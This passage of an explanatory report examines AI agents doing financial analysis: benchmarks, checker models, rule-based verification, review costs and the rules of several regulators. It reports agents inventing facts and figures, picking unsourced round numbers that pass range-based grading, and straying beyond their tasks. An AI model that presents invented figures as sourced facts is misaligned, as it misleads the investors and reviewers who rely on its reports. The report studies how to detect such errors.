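Lu and colleagues built their own test, GAUGE, to allow for such differences. Programs check items with a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. The discount rate has to be within 3.74 points of one analyst's figure and can't be unusual for the industry. The agent must also supply a file that gives a source for each key assumption, and citing a source that doesn't exist limits its score.

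On this test, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.4, the highest of 24 agents. Twelve senior analysts averaged 88.3, while 18 junior analysts averaged 66.0 and 25 finance students averaged 43.2. Fable 5 passed 93% of the mechanical checks, about the same as the senior analysts, but it passed 78% of the judgment checks, compared with 89% for the senior analysts. The comparison favours the people because they typically spent more than three hours on a task, while the agents had to stop after 30 minutes.

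Grading against a range is fairer than grading against a single answer, but it does not reliably catch invented figures. An agent that writes 9.5% because it is a common discount rate gets full marks if the figure lies in the range, even if it did no work to reach it. The researchers tested the industry ranges by shifting professionals' figures by twice the usual disagreement between analysts, or about three percentage points for the discount rate. A third of the altered figures still fell within the ranges.

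AI agents seem more likely than professionals to pick a discount rate without calculating it. A discount rate normally comes from a formula with several inputs, such as the interest rate on the company's debt, so the result is seldom round. In professional workbooks, 12% of the rates were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 40% in the agents' workbooks. An analyst may round a rate on purpose, so this does not prove that any one figure was invented.

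Whether a chosen figure, such as the 8% growth rate for Tarn, is acceptable depends on its label in the workbook. BankerToolBench's category of made-up data includes offer prices typed in without a source and placeholder estimates of savings, which a clear label could have made acceptable. The invented trial results for eblasakimab would have been unacceptable under any label, because a trial has a result whether or not the agent can find it. The agent should have left the entry blank. An agent that labels its assumptions can still invent facts, so a test needs to check for both unlabeled assumptions and invented facts.

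Training on professional workbooks may make the difference harder to see. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 146 successful attempts at GAUGE's training tasks, its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score barely changed. The gains came mostly on quantities that the test grades by whether they fall within a range. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the usual range of professionals' numbers but not the judgment behind them.

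## The work of checking AI-generated figures

An analyst's note on a company might contain 60 figures. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the note has a 45% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). To check a figure, a reviewer has to open the filing, find the line and confirm the period and unit. At three minutes each, all 60 take three hours. The average note has 0.6 wrong figures, so the reviewer spends an average of five hours for every error found.

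An error rate of 1% is optimistic for some systems. The NumTrace study found rates of 5% or more in agents' reports, and at 5%, a note with 60 figures has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Three minutes is an average, and confirming that a figure was invented can take longer because it may require searching the whole filing.

Errors are rarely independent, however. An agent that reads one column from the wrong year gets every figure in that column wrong. Suppose the 60 figures fall into ten groups of six, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. A note still averages 0.6 wrong figures, but only about 10% of notes contain any errors, and those usually contain six.

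Spot checks are more effective when errors are clustered. A reviewer who checks ten of the 60 figures at random has a 17% chance of finding a single wrong figure, but a 68% chance of finding at least one in a wrong group of six. Checking one figure from each group would reveal every wrong group in 30 minutes. A reviewer can't know the exact groups, but can approximate them by checking one figure from each source table.

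### A second model as checker

Before a person sees an answer, a firm can have a second language model check it against the filing. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this task. The model receives a question, text from a filing and an answer, and must classify the answer as correct or false.

According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the test starts from passages of about 500 tokens, taken from 10-Ks and three other kinds of filing. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a true and a false answer for each question, and human experts validated some of these answers. Ji and colleagues then surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and varied whether the relevant part came at the beginning, middle or end.

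Scores on this test usually take the form of an F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall, R, is the share of false answers that the checker catches. Precision, P, is the share of its alarms that are real. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 0.882 on the short passages in *PHANTOM* (Ji et al., NeurIPS 2025), higher than any closed model tested, according to a blog post on an accounting software site (Thrift, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.916, but it had written the answers it was judging. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did little better than guessing. All the models did worse on longer texts. Ji and colleagues report that fine-tuning on their data is a promising remedy.

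Some of this success may come from the length of the answers rather than from reading the filing. Chen and colleagues found that PHANTOM's false answers average 77 words, compared with 35 for its true ones. Based on their figures, a rule that flags every answer of 55 words or more would catch about three quarters of the false answers and wrongly flag about a quarter of the true ones. On an even mix of the two, that rule would have an F1 score of about 0.75.

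The test also contains few answers that add information that cannot be confirmed from the filing, which is the kind of error most relevant to invented figures. These make up 18% of the false answers, while about 81% misrepresent something in the filing.

Chen and colleagues tested which errors a checker misses by generating new false answers of nine kinds. The checker missed 7% of those with an altered number, 26% of those with an unsupported inference and 47% of those in PHANTOM's original style. (The paper's tables are inconsistent for several kinds, but not for altered numbers.) Answers with an altered number were mostly identical to the correct answer, and the checker generally did worse the more an answer differed from the correct one. An invented figure often comes in a new sentence, such as one about Tarn Kettles' online orders, so the checker may miss more than 7% of such cases.

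A revised prompt raised the checker's overall accuracy from 80% to 96%. But with that prompt, the checker compares each answer with the correct one, which a firm checking a new note does not have.

### Ten wrong figures in a thousand

These tests contain far more errors than most real work does, which makes checkers look more useful than they are. Suppose 1,000 figures include 10 wrong ones, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong figures and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones:

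- true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50

Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or 15%, are real. Reviewing all 59 at three minutes each still takes only about three hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000 figures. However, the checker misses one error, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

Panda measured both rates for financial statements in the FinVerBench test, which uses the income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. A program changed one number in some copies, typically by between 0.5% and 20%. The models received 43 unaltered sets of statements and 62 with an error, along with a list of relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

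The table shows the results for five of the 14 models. The last two columns show each model's rates applied to 1,000 sets of statements, of which 10 contain an error.

| Model | Errors caught | Unaltered sets flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 5 | 207 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 9 | 737 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 10 | 944 |
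| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 990 |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered sets. GPT-5.5 flagged every set, so its precision in the test was 59%, the share of sets that contained an error. Among the 1,000 sets in the table, its precision would be 1%.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. Its sum was correct, but the shortened statements left out other current assets worth $16.8 billion. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 involved a real difference with a harmless explanation, so a calculator would not have prevented them. Panda acknowledges that the prompt may have encouraged the mistake by listing simplified sums. With complete statements or a better prompt, the models might raise far fewer false alarms.

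Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. Many of the altered numbers had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. The 43 unaltered sets are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. It could be as high as 8%, which would mean about 81 false alarms in the example.

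Two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, flagged every unaltered set. A firm therefore needs to retest its checker whenever it changes the model.

### Contradictions in long documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents FinED-Bench, a test that uses whole documents, from research reports to contracts. It contains 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. GPT-4o wrote the errors and did a first round of filtering, and five financial experts then removed unsuitable ones. A model has to quote the faulty sentence and name the kind of error.

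GPT-4o had the best overall score, an F1 of 0.48. It caught 67% of the errors, and 38% of its alarms were correct. It may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written. The table shows its results for four kinds of error involving numbers.

| Kind of error | Errors caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
| Missing number | 74% | 55% |
| Different numbers for the same thing | 60% | 9% |
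| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% |

GPT-4o was good at finding errors visible in a single sentence and poor at finding those that required comparing passages or redoing a sum. The scoring is strict and counts a real error as a false alarm if the model puts it in the wrong category. Scores were also lower on longer documents. The best F1 score for any model was 0.60 on short industry reports and 0.10 on bond prospectuses.

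GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o, caught half of the errors in a small English version of the test with 56 documents, and 57% of its alarms were correct. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 document fragments, nearly half of them with planted errors, raised its F1 score on the main test from 0.43 to 0.54, above GPT-4o's.

Newer models do considerably better in a test by Kensho, an AI company owned by the financial data firm S&P Global. Financial experts planted one contradiction in each of 375 documents, half of which were longer than 35,000 tokens, for *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025). The model had to list every contradiction it could find and quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted contradictions. Kensho's 2026 update, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, reports 76% for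 GPT-5.5. That model found 84% in quarterly filings and 60% in bond disclosures, which are about twice as long on average.

GPT-5 also flagged contradictions that nobody had planted. Financial experts judged more than half of these to be real mistakes in the original documents, about one per financial document.

GPT-5.5 flagged every set of statements in FinVerBench but did well on Kensho's test, probably in part because that test supplies complete documents, so fewer totals appear to lack a part. The model also has to quote its evidence, so false alarms take less time to check. Lovering and colleagues point out that contradictions are often hard to find but easy to verify, because a reviewer can compare two quoted passages in moments. An alarm without a clear reason takes longer to resolve, and *AuditBench*, which tests models as auditors, reports that the models have significant trouble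 explaining the errors they detect.

Checking a note for contradictions won't catch an invented figure that appears only once. If a note gives online orders as 31% of Tarn's sales and never mentions them again, it contains no contradiction, so the checker has to compare the figure with a source.

### Checks that need no language model

Ordinary programs can do some of that comparison, and they give the same result every time. American companies use a machine-readable format called XBRL to tag the figures in their filings. Each tag identifies an item, such as revenue, and comes with a period and a unit. A program can look up Tarn's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, find $200 million, and flag a note that gives $180 million.

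The table shows four such checks and an error at Tarn that each would catch or miss.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match the figure to its XBRL tag | Revenue of $180 million, from the wrong year | A wrong adjusted operating margin, because adjusted figures normally have no tag |
| Recompute the ratio | Revenue growth of 10% instead of 11.1% | Growth worked out correctly from the wrong inputs |
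| Test whether the balance sheet balances | Assets of $310 million against liabilities and equity of $298 million | An invented debt of $12 million that closes the gap |
| Look for the figure on the source page | Online orders at 31% of sales | Gross profit of $63 million, from the next column |

Matching to tags is hard because the program has to identify which tag corresponds to the words in the note, and because companies tag the same item differently. Panda started with 50 companies but dropped seven because they used non-standard tags or lacked key items. It also left out a test on depreciation because companies tag it too inconsistently.

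Panda also built a program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether net profit is the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. It raised no false alarms and caught 53% of the errors in the full collection of altered statements. It found every error in the links between statements but only 14% of those in comparisons between years. The size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it. It caught a 0.5% change in a number that its rules covered but missed a 20% change in one they did not.

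With 30 rules instead of 15, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set. One of the new rules required capital expenditure to equal the cash spent on investing, which is not true when a company also buys another business. The first 15 rules raised no false alarms, partly because Panda calculated total liabilities as assets minus equity where a company had not tagged them, which guaranteed that the balance sheet would balance.

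Allowing for rounding creates another trade-off. When the program ignored differences of up to 1%, the share of errors it caught fell from 53% to 39%. With a 5% tolerance, the share fell to 22%.

The last check in the table, looking for the figure on the source page, has had a larger trial. The consultancy Tesseract Academy, in *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), applied it to answers from 16 setups to FinanceBench's public questions. The work is the consultancy's own, but the answers and the human verdicts on them are public, so others can repeat it.

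People had marked about 500 of the 1,617 answers that gave a figure as wrong. A program flagged 638 of the answers because their figure was not on the source page. About 290 of the flagged answers were wrong, so the program caught 57% of the errors. The other flagged answers were correct, and many of them contained ratios or averages that appear on no page. Among the answers the program did not flag, 78% were correct, compared with 69% of all the answers.

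Searching the whole filing for a figure, instead of just the source page, caught only 3.6% of the errors. A typical filing in the collection contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the source page, so a wrong figure will usually match a number somewhere in the filing by chance.

Tesseract Academy also tried to reduce false alarms by excusing any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the cited numbers. This excused 629 of the 638 figures, because so many numbers can be combined to produce almost any result. A program can check a calculation much more reliably when the model writes it out. When the written arithmetic was incorrect, the answer was wrong 91% of the time, but only 1.4% of answers had such an error.

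In the trial, the program received the correct page, as identified by FinanceBench's annotators. A live system would have to use the page the model cites, and if that page came from the wrong year's filing, a wrong figure would pass. Nearly a third of the answers in the trial were wrong. The check flagged about 31% of the correct answers, so if only 10 figures in 1,000 were wrong, it would raise roughly 6 true alarms and 310 false ones.

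### How many errors people catch

Human reviewers do well when they know which claim to check. In *FinDVer* (2024), experts judged claims against company reports with 93% accuracy, compared with 76% for GPT-4o.

They do much worse when they have to find the errors themselves. He and colleagues gave 100 of their documents to two second-year finance students, who caught 61% of the errors that needed only general knowledge, 45% of those that needed financial knowledge and 44% of those that needed reasoning. The students missed roughly half of the errors overall, but about 84% of their alarms were correct. Experienced analysts would probably find more errors.

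The two tests used different documents and people, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. Still, the gap is a reason to give reviewers a list of figures to confirm one by one instead of asking for a general read-through. Neither study had people review an AI-written analyst's note, and nobody appears to have published a count of the wrong figures analysts catch in such notes.

Careful checking is slow even for professionals. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that verifying the tables in one financial report takes four hours on average, and that large teams spend weeks reviewing a document like a 10-K. The contradictions that GPT-5 found in published documents had remained despite whatever review their authors had done.

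There is little evidence on how much time AI saves once someone has checked the work. The saving depends on how long the task takes by hand, and that time already includes much of the checking if the analyst looks up each figure. If an agent drafts a 60-figure note in ten minutes and a full check takes three hours, the agent saves nearly two hours on a note that would have taken five hours by hand, and nothing on one that would have taken three.

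The potential saving is greater for larger tasks. The times recorded in the FrontierFinance test imply that an agent saves more than 14 hours on a financial model, even after an expert's check, if the workbook needs no repairs. But the graders judged that most of Claude Opus 4.6's workbooks would be quicker to rebuild than to fix. In those cases, the checking time is added to the 18 hours that a human expert needs to build the model.

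An AI checker may make reviewers faster, although the best evidence comes from outside finance. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* reports that experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies in the same time when an AI tool showed them suspicious claims with the evidence. At that pace, they would need about 39% less time to find the same number of inconsistencies.

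### Errors that reach clients

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, September 2026) reports a survey of finance professionals in which 62% believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 38% were confident that none had.

The sponsor was Macabacus, which sells software for building financial models and presentations and has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), Macabacus argues that most firms lack the layer of review needed to catch such errors. The company surveyed its 75,000 users, who may differ from other finance professionals, and Randall does not say how many answered.

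The headline of Randall's article overstates the survey's findings. The 62% is a share of people, not firms, and it includes errors that went only to colleagues. It also covers AI errors of any kind, so it does not measure how often a wrong figure got through, let alone an invented one.

Many of these respondents were guessing. According to Randall, 46% of those who believed an error had escaped chose "probably, but no one noticed". Taken literally, this means about 33% of all respondents had a firmer reason for their belief. If the 46% is instead a share of everyone surveyed, only 16% did.

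The survey is more informative about checking, because people can report that work from experience. Eighty-five percent of respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and other content before they go to a client. At three minutes per figure, 30 minutes is enough to check ten of the 60 figures in a note. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, which include accuracy checks and a set review process.

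Junior staff were also more likely than senior staff to say AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations (43% of analysts and associates, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors). Junior staff often produce the drafts and senior staff have to find the mistakes, so the time AI saves an analyst may become extra checking time for a director. The published results do not break down checking time by rank, so they can't show how often this happens.

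## What regulators require of firms that publish AI-generated figures

Suppose a broker sends clients a research note recommending that they buy shares in Tarn Kettles. According to the note, online orders made up 31% of Tarn's sales last quarter, but the analyst's AI tool invented that figure and nobody at the broker checked it.

In China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Singapore, the broker is responsible for the invented 31% figure much as it would be if the analyst had made it up. The analyst who wrote the note, or the manager who approved it, may also be held responsible. The rules differ mainly in whether an honest mistake counts as a breach and in which records the broker must keep of its figures' sources.

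### China's ban on unverified AI data

The Securities Association of China, the self-regulatory body for Chinese brokers, uses the most direct wording. In October 2026 it sent brokers a report on their research business in 2025. According to a short Eastmoney news item, *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* ("Securities Association report: analysts barred from directly relying on unverified AI-generated content", 2026), the association found that brokers had generally not defined where analysts could use AI and had no requirements for AI-supplied material. It also found that a few analysts had used false AI-generated content in public without verifying it.

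The association recommended that brokers set up an internal review of AI content to check its accuracy, logic and compliance with the rules. It also barred analysts from directly adopting unverified AI-generated data, opinions, market projections or conclusions. The analyst in the Tarn example would have broken this ban by using the 31% figure unchecked, even if it had been correct.

The news item mentions no penalty for violating the ban. It also does not define verification, so a broker might argue that a second language model had verified the 31%, although such checkers miss many errors. The ban probably has less legal force than a regulation would, because it appears in a statistical report next to recommendations.

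Li (2026), in the Securities Times column *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, writes that industry norms have required a review of AI content for the first time. The existing code already required brokers to have a dedicated analyst review each report before publication, but it had no procedure for AI. Li argues that the analyst who signs a report remains responsible for it. He traces many errors to an earlier stage, when public information, meeting notes, purchased data and AI output are mixed with no common system for tracing them. A reviewer who receives the finished Tarn note cannot tell which of these sources the 31% came from.

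### The Founder Securities note

Li mentions invented industry data in signed reports but gives no examples. Journalists documented a case from June 2026, but the error was in a date, not a figure.

Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, said in a note on the housing market that the State Council, China's cabinet, had discussed property at an executive meeting on 7 June 2026. Economic Information Daily's *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026) compared the passage with government records and found that it matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The cabinet held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, and the closest one, two days earlier, did not deal with property.

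Nobody has established the cause. People in the industry told the newspaper that a complete, accurate text with a wrong date is typical of AI errors, and the article suggests that the analysts' tool had picked up a web page with an altered date. But a person updating an old note could have made the same mistake. Either way, the error is closer to a misread figure than an invented one.

The remedy depends on where the false date came from. If a model changed the date, a link to the government's own page would have exposed the error at once. If the false date came from a web page, a link to that page would have seemed to confirm it, and only a check against the official record would have caught the error.

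Tian Lihui, dean of finance at Nankai University, proposed three requirements in the article. Brokers should link every policy statement and figure to its original source. They should have people check key items such as policy dates and core data, and not let AI output these directly. They should also keep a record of AI edits that traces them to a particular employee.

The newspaper lists several recent penalties for research misconduct involving conflicts of interest, poor supervision of staff, leaked opinions and bribery. None of these cases concerns AI, and the article reports no penalty for Founder.

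### American rules for brokers

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that the SEC oversees. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral, which means that they apply whatever tools a broker uses. Three of them bear on the 31%:

- Rule 2210, on communications with the public, requires a broker to give "a sound basis for evaluating the facts" and prohibits false or misleading statements, as Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* sets out. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) confirms that these standards cover text from a person or a machine.
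- Rule 2241, on equity research, requires policies reasonably designed to ensure that purported facts in a report rest on reliable information.
- Rule 3110, on supervision, requires a system for overseeing staff that is reasonably designed for the broker's business.

The 31% figure is a false statement under Rule 2210 even if nobody meant to mislead. It does not by itself prove a breach of the other two rules, because a reasonable system can still let an error through. A broker with no procedure for checking AI output would have a much weaker defence than one whose reviewer missed a figure.

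The type of document and its readers determine how closely a firm must review a figure before publishing it. The first row of the table comes from FINRA Rule 2210 itself, and the other rows draw on FINRA's answers to common questions about the rule.

| Where the wrong figure appears | Review before it goes out |
|---|---|
| The broker's own research report, sent to the public | A qualified supervisor must approve it |
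| Another firm's research report, sent only to institutions | No approval needed if the broker has written procedures for review |
| General commentary on the day's market, with no recommendation | No approval needed |
| A chatbot's reply to one customer | Written procedures must cover it, but nobody has to read every reply first |

The requirements are therefore lightest for chatbot replies and routine commentary, which software can produce in the largest quantities. FINRA drew most of these distinctions for emails and newsletters written by people. An employee who answers a customer's question about Tarn's online sales has usually looked up the answer or knows that they haven't, but a chatbot may give a figure whether or not it has looked one up.

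### What FINRA's latest reports add

FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was its first with a section on generative AI. The most common use among brokers was summarising documents and extracting information from them, the task that Bing got wrong with Gap's results. Other uses included drafting reports and automating financial models.

FINRA's report defines hallucinations as any inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, so a broker's count of them would not show how many figures had no source. FINRA suggests testing a tool's accuracy before use, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people review its output. Firms "may want to consider" these practices, so a broker does not break a rule just by skipping them.

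The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of brokers had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, because employees may use chatbots their firms have not reported or do not know about.

FINRA is now more concerned about agents, which it warns can stray beyond their task and compound hallucinated errors. An agent that invented Tarn's 31% might then use it to calculate online revenue of $62 million, forecast delivery costs from that amount and recommend the shares based on that forecast. FINRA also warns of "limited auditability", meaning it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to the firm's systems, no access to trading or payments, clear authority to shut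 an agent down and detailed logs of its activity. Most of these protect customers' accounts, and only the logs would help someone trace the source of the 31%.

FINRA's other work in 2026 adds little detail. None of the titles in its list of *Notices* for the year mentions AI. In July it asked for comments on a broader revision of Rule 2210, including the standard for communications that contain recommendations. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives the proposed text.

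### The SEC's certification and fraud rules

The SEC's Regulation AC requires an analyst to certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views, and to disclose whether their pay is connected to those views. The SEC introduced it in 2003, after analysts had publicly praised shares they privately disparaged. The certificate covers the analyst's opinions but not the report's facts, so an analyst who sincerely likes Tarn can truthfully sign it for a note containing the false 31%.

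Regulation AC might matter more if the model also supplied the opinion. An analyst who asked a model for a rating and signed the result without forming a view would be falsely certifying that the rating reflected their personal view.

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the online share of a kitchenware company's sales might well qualify. But the rule also requires intent or recklessness, so an analyst who believed the 31% figure has not committed fraud merely by being wrong. The SEC would have to show, for example, that the analyst knew the tool often invented figures and published its output anyway. Investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, face a stricter standard because some of the fraud provisions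 that apply to them require only negligence.

The SEC's examiners are also paying attention to AI, but a reader searching their priorities for "AI" could miss it. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) notes that the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027 use that term throughout.

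### Investment recommendations in the EU and Britain

The EU's rules on investment recommendations date from 2016 and do not mention language models, yet they separate facts from assumptions more clearly than the American ones. Delegated Regulation 2016/958, which supplements the Market Abuse Regulation, tells anyone who produces a recommendation to:

- distinguish facts clearly from estimates and opinions
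- use reliable sources, or state clearly where there is doubt about one
- label forecasts and price targets, and give the material assumptions behind them
- be able to substantiate the recommendation if the regulator asks

An analyst who forecasts 8% growth for Tarn and labels it an assumption complies with these rules. The note breaks them because it presents the 31% figure as a fact and no reliable source supports it. The regulation also requires a recommendation to name the people who produced it, so that the regulator knows whom to ask.

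The Market Abuse Regulation treats spreading false information about a security as manipulation if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. This is easier to prove than the recklessness Rule 10b-5 requires. An analyst who pasted in the 31% without opening Tarn's filing could not escape liability just by having believed the figure, but the regulator would still have to show that it gave a false or misleading signal about the shares.

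In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a statement on the use of AI in services for retail investors, such as advice and portfolio management. ESMA said that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and that firms should keep records of how they use AI, including the data sources. The statement does not specifically cover research notes.

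Britain kept the EU's rules on recommendations when it left the bloc. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also requires firms' communications with clients to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Under the Senior Managers Regime, each major part of a firm's business has a named executive whom the FCA can penalise for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. If the Tarn note came from a research department that used AI with no checks, the executive responsible for that department could be liable as well as the firm. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on the existing ones.

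### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a different approach by issuing AI guidelines for the whole financial sector on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Writing about an earlier draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that it covered capital markets firms and that MAS gave hallucinations as one reason for acting.

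The guidelines' requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability apply from October 2028. A broker will therefore have to decide who is responsible for its research tool a year before it has to meet MAS's expectations on managing the tool from development to retirement. The later requirements are likely to matter more for invented figures, because a committee can oversee a tool without anyone measuring how often it invents numbers.

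Brokers can start before the deadlines. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook with case studies, written with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm when assessing its risks. The 31% figure is already a problem under the Securities and Futures Act, which prohibits false statements likely to induce people to trade if the person making them should reasonably have known they were false.

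### When the auditor uses AI

Most checks on a research note compare it with the company's accounts, which auditors have examined. If an auditor's tool invented a figure that ended up in Tarn's annual report, a program that checked the broker's note against the report would accept the figure.

Audit regulators have so far issued guidance on this risk, but little of it is specific to invented figures. In July 2024, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, reported on conversations with audit firms. The firms mainly used generative AI for administrative work and research. They said the person using a tool remained responsible for the result, and that supervisors should review it as carefully as work done without AI.

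Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance in June 2025 on using AI in audits and documenting that use. It also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approved their automated tools, and found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm could not tell an inspector whether a tool had made its audits more or less accurate.

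### What an examiner could trace

Suppose an American examiner doubts the 31% a year after the note came out. The table lists what the broker might have on file.

| Record | Must the broker keep it? | What it shows about the 31% |
|---|---|---|
| The published note | Yes | That the broker published the figure |
| The name of the supervisor who approved it | Yes | Who let it through |
| The source of any chart or table | Yes | Where the figure came from, if it was in a chart |
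| The source of any projected return | Yes, from February 2027 | Nothing, because the 31% describes the past |
| The AI tool's inputs and outputs | FINRA suggests it | Whether the tool had a source |

The broker has to keep its communications for at least three years. Rule 2210 requires the file to include the source of any statistical table, chart or graph, but has no equivalent requirement for a figure in a sentence. The broker should therefore have a note of the source of the 31% if it appeared in a pie chart, but may not have one if the analyst wrote it into a paragraph.

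The requirement in the fourth row is new. Rule 2210 has generally barred brokers from projecting investment performance, with exceptions such as price targets in research, which need a reasonable basis and an explanation of the valuation method (Federal Register (2026)). A change that takes effect on 1 February 2027 allows more projections. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* reports that FINRA amended the proposal for this change to make firms keep records of the source of any projection or targeted return. A broker that told clients to expect 12% a year from Tarn's shares would need a record of that figure's source.

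The last row has caused some confusion. FINRA's December 2025 report lists ongoing monitoring as something to consider, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". Archive Intel, a record-keeping vendor, points out that many commentators have read this as a new duty to keep prompts and drafts, when it is only a suggestion about managing AI systems. Archive Intel would presumably gain from the stricter reading, which makes its argument more credible. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that record-keeping rules do apply to AI-generated content such as a chatbot's replies. A broker must therefore keep a chatbot's replies to customers but may not have to keep the input used to generate them.

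That gap matters because an invented figure has no source to find. The examiner can search Tarn's filing and establish that the 31% is not there, but the analyst might have heard it from Tarn's management, bought it from a data company or estimated it from card payments. Without a complete log, the examiner has to rely on the analyst's memory of a single figure from a year ago. A complete log lets the examiner search everything the tool received, see that it included neither the 31% nor the numbers needed to calculate it, and find where the tool first wrote the figure.

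Logs would be too long for an examiner to read, but a program could search them in seconds. The search agent that Suresh and colleagues tested on FinanceBench used about 115,000 tokens per question, so a note with 60 figures might generate up to 6.9 million tokens, or about five million words. Without logs or source links, the examiner would have to check each figure by hand, and would still not know which of the wrong figures a model had invented.

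If an agent copies its results into a spreadsheet as fixed numbers and a person then edits the spreadsheet, the agent's log won't include the edits that led to the published figure. Tian's proposal covers this by asking brokers to tie each AI edit to an employee. FINRA's suggestion to record the model's version is also useful, because a later version given the same prompt may not repeat the mistake.

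### No enforcement case so far

No regulator appears to have published an enforcement case over a figure invented by a language model. The closest American cases concern "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate what their AI can do. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) cites such charges as a reason for brokers to describe their AI accurately. In the SEC's first two such cases, in March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 over false statements that people had made about the firms' use of AI.

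Cases about research reports mostly concern conflicts of interest. FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million in 2025 for failures of disclosure and supervision in its research, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* page. SIFMA's *Form Meets Function* (2025) explains that FINRA's research rules followed a 2003 settlement between regulators and large financial firms. The focus on conflicts is partly due to this history, because the rules were a response to analysts with a motive to mislead. A model that invents Tarn's 31% has no stake in the shares, and disclosing the broker's interests would not warn readers that the figure was invented.

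The absence of cases is only weak evidence that such figures are rare or harmless. A regulator could punish the broker for the 31% figure as an ordinary misleading statement without mentioning AI, particularly if the broker had kept no log and nobody knew how the figure arose. Brokers can also correct an error quietly before anyone complains. The SEC has moved to what it calls a "back to basics" enforcement agenda, but Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, warns brokers not to take this as a change in what regulators care about.

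### Whether AI figures need rules of their own

The argument for relying on existing duties is that they apply to a statement regardless of the tool that produced it. The 31% would mislead a client just as much if the analyst had invented it, and each of the five jurisdictions already had a rule against misleading investors before chatbots existed. A rule written for today's models may also become outdated quickly. FINRA used similar reasoning when it dropped an express "reasonable basis" requirement for projections in a letter to the SEC (FINRA, 2026). According to FindKnowDo, FINRA considered the clause unnecessary because other rules already bar unreasonable claims.

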